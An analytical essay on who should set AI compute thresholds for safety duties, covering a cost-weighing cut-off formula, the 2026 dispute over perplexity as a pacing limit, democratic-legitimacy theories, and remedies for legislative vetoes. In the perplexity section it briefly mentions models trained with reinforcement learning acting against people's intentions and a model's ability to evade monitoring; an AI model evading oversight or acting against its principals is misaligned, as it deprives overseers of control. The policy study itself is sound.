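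The costs of the two errors determine where the cut-off should be. Suppose a rule-maker has to decide whether to impose safety duties on a type of AI model that is dangerous with probability *p*. Let *F* be the cost of a false alarm (imposing duties on a harmless model) and *M* the cost of a miss (exempting a dangerous one). Imposing duties has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and exempting the model has an expected cost of *pM*. The duties are the better choice when

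(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, which rearranges to *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

| Cost of a miss | Impose duties if the probability of danger exceeds |
|---|---|
| Equal to a false alarm | 50% |
| 9 times a false alarm | 10% |
| 99 times a false alarm | 1% |
| 999 times a false alarm | 0.1% |

Suppose experts agree that a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP has a 1 percent chance of being dangerous and one trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a 10 percent chance. A rule-maker who thinks missing a dangerous model is 99 times as bad as flagging a safe one should set the threshold at 10²⁵, while one who thinks it is nine times as bad should set it at 10²⁶. Both accept the same evidence, so the tenfold difference comes entirely from how they weigh the two errors.

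The formula assumes that the duties prevent all the harm a dangerous model would do. If they prevent only half of it, the cut-off rises to *F*/(*F* + *M*/2), which is about 18 percent instead of 10 when a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm. The formula also adds together different people's losses. Developers and their customers bear most of the losses from false alarms, while a miss could hurt almost anyone, so weighing one group's losses against another's is a further value choice. Finally, people who count human extinction among the possible misses may set *M* so high that the cut-off is practically zero and every model needs safety duties, almost regardless of the evidence.

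### Whether experts can leave the values to others

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner that scientists don't have to accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and let other people weigh the consequences. In the compute example, the experts would publish only their estimates of 1 percent and 10 percent.

Rudner had anticipated this. Someone who reports a probability has still accepted the claim that the evidence supports that number, and could be wrong about it. *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments, partly by examining how they have to report their results. For example, an adviser may have to call a risk low, medium or high. If the adviser's estimate is close to a boundary, choosing the label means deciding which mistake would be worse.

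Jeffrey's reply is still good practical advice, because a legislature would learn much more from estimates for several possible thresholds than from one recommended number. But choosing the threshold still requires a value judgment, and who makes it becomes more important if the experts leave it to others.

Experts can also state their value choices openly. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, drafted a definition for laws or voluntary agreements that would limit how much computing power companies use to make AI more capable. They wanted a definition that companies could not escape by relabeling their work and that reasonable experts would apply the same way. They stated that they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work, so a legislator who disagrees knows which part of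 the definition to change.

The claim that thresholds involve value choices is therefore right about cut-offs, but it applies much less to other details. How to count the operations in a training run is mostly a technical question, unless the counting method changes which models exceed the cut-off.

### The dispute over perplexity

People who agree on how much harm errors do can still disagree about what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, started a public argument about this by proposing in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that AI developers compare their models by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it always gave the correct token a probability of one in eight, its perplexity would be 8, the same as if it were guessing among eight equally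 likely tokens. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss.

Pachocki wanted developers to agree on common limits, using perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until people could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. He also published scores for 13 OpenAI models, which the company had tested on text from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. Cotra and Denain (2026), who work at METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that since early 2026 loss had been falling about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025.

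On December 4, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but thought loss had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) describes them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

One drawback of a limit on loss is that loss covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, in which it practices tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the less capable model first. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) credits reinforcement learning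 with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3.

Kaplan's other objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could, at almost no cost, change their training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. Or they could put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed reinforcement-learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

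*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A model that never produced the letter Z would have infinite perplexity on ordinary text but could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice that trick but might miss subtler ones, and it could sometimes be unclear whether a company was cheating or had just changed its methods. Larsen et al. still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party adjudicates, because developers could improve an imperfect standard over time.

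In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that pretraining scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He still calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. He also quotes a METR employee who thinks perplexity is much better than compute alone, because companies have become much more efficient at using compute.

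Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from Kaplan reported by 凤凰网. The models below that level do not meet California's definition of a frontier model. If the EU raised its threshold to 10²⁶, the Commission would have to designate them individually. Kaplan thinks compute may still be the most important resource in AI research, but his figures weaken the case for raising thresholds in step with the largest training runs.

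Part of this dispute is scientific. More data could show how well loss predicts what a finished model can do, and auditors could test how easily they detect gaming. But the participants also want to control different things. A limit on pretraining slows general progress, while Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Choosing among these means deciding which dangers matter most. Both companies advising on the limit would have to obey it, so neither is disinterested.

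### Majone's regulators and Lafont's citizens

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed in the company's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They did say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, which is close to the claim that a value choice binding everyone needs democratic authorization, but leaves open how often society must give that authorization.

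The political scientist Giandomenico Majone thought a legislature's initial delegation of power could be enough to make a regulator's decisions legitimate. In *Europe's 'Democratic Deficit'* (1998), he argued that elected majorities should decide policies that take from some people to give to others. Independent regulators may do better with policies that can make nearly everyone better off, because elections give politicians reasons to break long-term promises. For example, a government might promise strict duties for AI developers and then relax them before an election because a large company threatened to move jobs abroad. A regulator with a narrow mandate and a fixed term has less reason to give in.

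Majone wanted regulators to be accountable through goals the legislature sets in statute, a duty to give reasons for their decisions, and judicial review. On this view, democratic authorization comes from the statute, and a standing veto brings back the electoral pressure that delegation was meant to keep out.

This works best if the statute has already settled the main value choice. Article 51(3) of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission to keep the compute threshold in line with the state of the art, but it doesn't specify how many harmless models the Commission may burden to catch a dangerous one. Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ would also relieve particular companies of costs and leave other people with more risk, so the change would be partly redistributive, and Majone reserved redistribution for majorities.

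His argument also fits an independent regulator better than a British minister or an American cabinet department. Without a legislative veto, a minister would still be a party politician but would have fewer people to persuade.

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects to what she calls blind deference. Citizens defer blindly when they have to obey decision-makers they cannot control, even if those decision-makers have better judgment. Lafont thinks citizens should be able to endorse the laws they live under as reasonable, or else challenge them effectively. She also argues that most policies need the public's cooperation, so experts who get too far ahead of public opinion are unlikely to achieve lasting results.

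A good reason to want some control over the exemption is that people whom an exempt AI model puts at risk cannot refuse the way a patient can. A patient who trusts a doctor can still ask for reasons, get a second opinion or refuse the treatment.

Legislators defer to others too. Few understand training compute, and many vote as their party tells them. If a chamber rejects a threshold on the whips' instructions, citizens are deferring to whips instead of experts. By Lafont's standard, a veto does the most good when it forces people to give reasons that the public can examine, and a party-line vote on a one-sentence American resolution does little to draw out such reasons.

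### Irreversible and worldwide risks

Majone's and Lafont's arguments both get stronger when a mistake could be irreversible. Politicians may care more about the next election than about a disaster that is unlikely to happen before it, which strengthens Majone's argument. Lafont's gets stronger because the losing side in a democracy can usually take consolation in the chance to win next time. If a vote to exempt some models led to an AI-assisted pandemic, its opponents could win the next election but still be unable to undo the damage.

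Irreversibility has a more definite effect on the threshold itself. The permanent damage from a miss is already part of *M*, so a rule-maker should not count it twice. But if next year's tests will show whether a type of model is dangerous, restricting it now keeps both options open, while releasing it may not, because nobody can recall weights that people have downloaded. A temporary restriction can therefore be worthwhile even when the probability of danger is somewhat below the cut-off. Restrictions can also do permanent harm. If a patient dies waiting for a medicine that AI would have helped find, the legislature cannot undo that harm by relaxing the threshold a year later.

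The risks also cross borders, and a legislature gets its authority only from its own voters. Kenyans cannot vote for the European Parliament or the US Congress, though a model that either body exempts could harm them. *The perpetual technological cage*, an essay by a signatory of the 2025 statement on superintelligence, argues that without a global consensus everyone would share the risks but not the benefits, and gives this as the reason for signing.

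This doesn't favor experts over legislators, because Kenyans did not choose the experts either. It does suggest that a legislature has stronger authority to restrict domestic companies than to let them impose risks on foreigners. A restriction can also deprive foreigners of something, such as a useful product, but that loss is usually easier to compensate than a catastrophe. An international agreement could give more of the affected people a voice, though many of them live under governments they cannot vote out.

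### Control through contestation

Philip Pettit's theory of democracy offers a defense of the claim that a power to reject provides authorization, even where legislators almost never use it and the claim seems weakest. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that people are free when nobody can interfere in their lives at will, so a government must be open to challenge by the people it governs. The people cannot write every rule themselves, but they can send one back, as a newspaper's editors can with articles they didn't write.

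On this account, a legislature can control a threshold without voting on it, as long as the rule-maker knows that members could reject it. The strategic model of vetoes leads to the same conclusion. But Pettit sets demanding conditions. The government must base its decisions on reasons that people can dispute, people must have a way to voice their objections, and a suitable body must give those objections a proper hearing.

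British motions against negative instruments often fail the last condition because they aren't debated in time. The EU does better because the European Parliament can debate an objection and state its reasons. American senators can force a vote, but it usually has no effect if the President supports the rule.

Pettit also doubts that an elected chamber is always the right place for a challenge. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), he argues that when party interest or public anger might lead to bad decisions, some of those decisions should go to bodies at arm's length from elected politicians. His theory supports a right to contest a threshold, but a court or an independent commission might sometimes protect that right better than a legislature. Wikimedia's objections to the UK's user-number thresholds got a longer hearing in court than they had from MPs in committee.

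### Participation, process and results

The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguishes input legitimacy, which a policy gains because citizens took part in making it, from output legitimacy, which it gains because it solves their problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013), Vivien Schmidt adds throughput, the quality of the process in between, which depends on whether decision-makers are competent, open and accountable, and whether they listen to the people affected.

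A veto mainly adds participation through elected members. It can improve results if they catch a mistake, or worsen them if they reject a sound threshold. Its effect on the process depends on whether members have time to read the evidence and must explain their votes.

Schmidt thinks good results and strong participation can each partly make up for a lack of the other, but a good process cannot make up for a lack of either. A bad process, however, can discredit both. If a legislature approved a sensible compute threshold after a secret deal with one developer, people would have reason to distrust both the vote and the threshold.

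Results are especially hard to judge for an AI threshold that guards against rare disasters. Suppose a disaster has a 1 percent chance of happening each year under a bad threshold and a 0.1 percent chance under a good one. The chance of getting through ten years without a disaster is then about 90 percent under the bad threshold and 99 percent under the good one. After ten years without a disaster, the public would still have very little evidence about which kind of threshold it had. AI thresholds therefore have to get more of their legitimacy from participation and process than limits on a pollutant that inspectors can measure every day.

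### When silence counts as consent

Most delegated thresholds take effect without a vote. Whether that amounts to consent depends on the circumstances. In *Moral Principles and Political Obligations* (1979), the philosopher A. John Simmons set out conditions for tacit consent. People must know that their silence will count as agreement, have a reasonable and definite period in which to object, and have an easy enough way to do so. Objecting must also not harm them too much.

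The three-month review of an EU compute threshold would meet some of these conditions, because members know when the period ends and what their silence means. British MPs know this too, but objecting is harder for them and can hurt those in the governing party politically. None of Simmons's conditions requires a good chance of winning, since democracies often bind people who lost a vote. But if members stay silent because the voting rule makes them sure to lose, their silence doesn't show what they think of the threshold.

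A low rejection rate proves little. Suppose two chambers each reject 1 percent of thresholds, about the rate in the European Parliament.

| | Chamber A | Chamber B |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that most members would oppose if they studied them | 10% | 1.1% |
| Share of those that the chamber manages to reject | 10% | 90% |
| Thresholds rejected | 1% | 1% |
| Share of surviving thresholds that most members would oppose | 9.1% | 0.1% |

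When chamber B does not veto a threshold, that is good evidence that it agrees with the threshold. In chamber A, a threshold that has been reviewed and not vetoed is almost as likely to be unwanted as one that nobody has reviewed. An observer could not tell the chambers apart from their rejection rates alone.

A proposal to change the EU's compute threshold would get far more attention than most delegated acts, so members' silence about it would mean more. But members also need information, and much of it belongs to the companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions removed confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and say where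 they depended on redacted evidence.

A legislature could ask to see such evidence in private, as intelligence committees do with state secrets. Members would then know more, but their constituents could not check how well they used it.

Companies have begun to publish more voluntarily. Besides the loss figures, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. This helps, but companies that disclose figures voluntarily can stop doing so.

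### The superintelligence statement

A legislature's silence would clearly not be enough for the people who signed an October 2025 statement on superintelligence. They called for a ban on developing it, "not lifted before" there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers would do it safely and controllably. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories included Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

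Like an affirmative procedure, the statement puts the burden of action on supporters of superintelligence. It also gives scientists and the public separate vetoes. The ban would stay if scientists agreed that a system was safe but the public opposed it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists were divided. This fits the distinction between facts and values fairly well, since scientists are best placed to estimate the probability of disaster and the public has a claim to decide what probability is acceptable.

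Someone would still have to decide when the conditions had been met. "Broad" consensus might mean 70 percent of researchers or 95 percent, and it would matter whether the survey included AI company employees. A legislative vote could count as evidence of public support, but a 51–49 party-line vote would hardly show strong support. The definition of superintelligence is also open to argument, because the context Mowshowitz quotes in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks rather than most.

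The Future of Life Institute organized the statement and published a US poll with it. In the poll, 64 percent said superintelligence should not be developed until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the status quo of unregulated development. According to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*, 30 percent of Americans thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that 95 percent of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence, but some people who rejected the status quo may have wanted only moderate regulation.

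The poll suggests that many Americans want experts to have a large role in this decision. It is much weaker evidence about whether they would support a particular threshold, because someone can favor waiting for scientific agreement without having a view on whether 10²⁶ FLOP is the right number.

### What politicization means

Political scientists sometimes call an issue politicized when it attracts more public attention and disagreement, which could be healthy for an AI threshold. Critics of vetoes mean something worse, which the cut-off formula helps to define. Members who disagree about how bad a false alarm or a miss would be are doing their job as elected representatives. A decision is politicized in the objectionable sense if it depends on who proposed the threshold or who will gain politically, or if someone distorts the estimate of danger to justify a result they already wanted.

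A party-line vote alone is weak evidence that party interest decided the outcome. One test is whether members would have voted differently if the other party had proposed the same number with the same evidence. Nobody can rerun a real vote that way, but researchers could show legislators or their staff the same threshold attributed to different rule-makers and compare their answers.

By this definition, a rule-maker can politicize a threshold before any chamber sees it. The EU's governments and Commission did so when they presented extra time for diesel carmakers as part of a measurement margin. Abolishing legislative vetoes would not have prevented this and would have removed one opportunity to expose it.

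### Remedies and their costs

Legislatures could make their vetoes less partisan, or make silence more meaningful, in several ways. Each has a cost.

The law could require a chamber to give reasons when it rejects a threshold. If members had to say whether they disputed the estimate of danger, the weighing of costs or the rule-maker's legal power, the rule-maker would know what to change. In the US, reasons would also help show whether a later rule was substantially the same as the rejected one. But a majority may agree on how to vote but not on why, and members can give respectable reasons for a decision they made on party grounds. If courts could review the reasons, companies would also have something new to litigate.

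The law could limit the grounds for a veto, as the EU's older scrutiny procedure does. This would make it harder to reject a threshold only because it came from an opponent. But it would also exclude the best justification for a veto, which is that elected members weigh the costs differently than the rule-makers do. Members who care about those costs would probably present their objections as legal ones, making the debate less honest.

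Mandatory approval votes would replace silence with a recorded decision. But they take time, and they add little if members routinely approve whatever the government proposes. A divided chamber could also block a necessary update by doing nothing. One compromise would require approval only for large changes, such as a new metric or a tenfold increase. The law would have to count small changes together. Otherwise, a rule-maker could exceed a tenfold increase without approval by doubling the threshold four times.

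If misses are much worse and harder to reverse than false alarms, a law could also let a stricter threshold take effect unless the chamber objected, but require the chamber's approval for a looser one. This would tend to make thresholds stricter over time, including ones that should loosen as technology improves. It would also be unclear whether a new metric counted as stricter or looser if it covered some models for the first time and exempted others.

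Unlike a veto, an expiry date would deal with a rule-maker that leaves an outdated threshold alone. If a threshold lapsed after three years, the rule-maker would have to defend the old number or propose another. The law must also say what happens if nobody acts in time. If the threshold disappears, opponents of regulation can win by delaying. Letting the old number continue for a limited period would reduce that risk, but also the pressure to decide.

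Legislatures could hire more technical staff. Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment from 1972 until it stopped funding the office in 1995. A similar office could check an agency's estimates and explain what each possible threshold would cover. Members would then rely less on lobbyists, and their failure to veto a threshold would be better evidence that they had found nothing wrong with it. The staff would cost money, and legislatures would compete with AI companies to hire them. A new majority might also close the office or pressure it for convenient answers. Even good staff could not tell members how much a missed danger matters compared with a false alarm.

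A citizens' assembly could help with that last question. Organizers choose its members at random, usually so that they resemble the population, and the members hear from experts before making recommendations. They could consider a group of models that are all equally likely to be dangerous, and decide how many harmless ones they would put under safety duties to avoid missing one dangerous one. If they would accept up to *k*, the duties would apply to models with at least a 1/(*k* + 1) probability of being dangerous, or 10 percent for *k* = 9. The legislature could then compare the rule-maker's threshold with that cut-off.

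Assemblies are slow and fairly expensive, and whoever chooses the experts and the questions can influence the result. Lafont's deeper objection to letting assemblies decide is that, after weeks of study, their members no longer think like the people they were chosen to resemble, and everyone else would have to defer to them as blindly as to any other experts. She would let assemblies advise and challenge the authorities. In this case, they would give the public and the legislature a reasoned recommendation before the review period ended.
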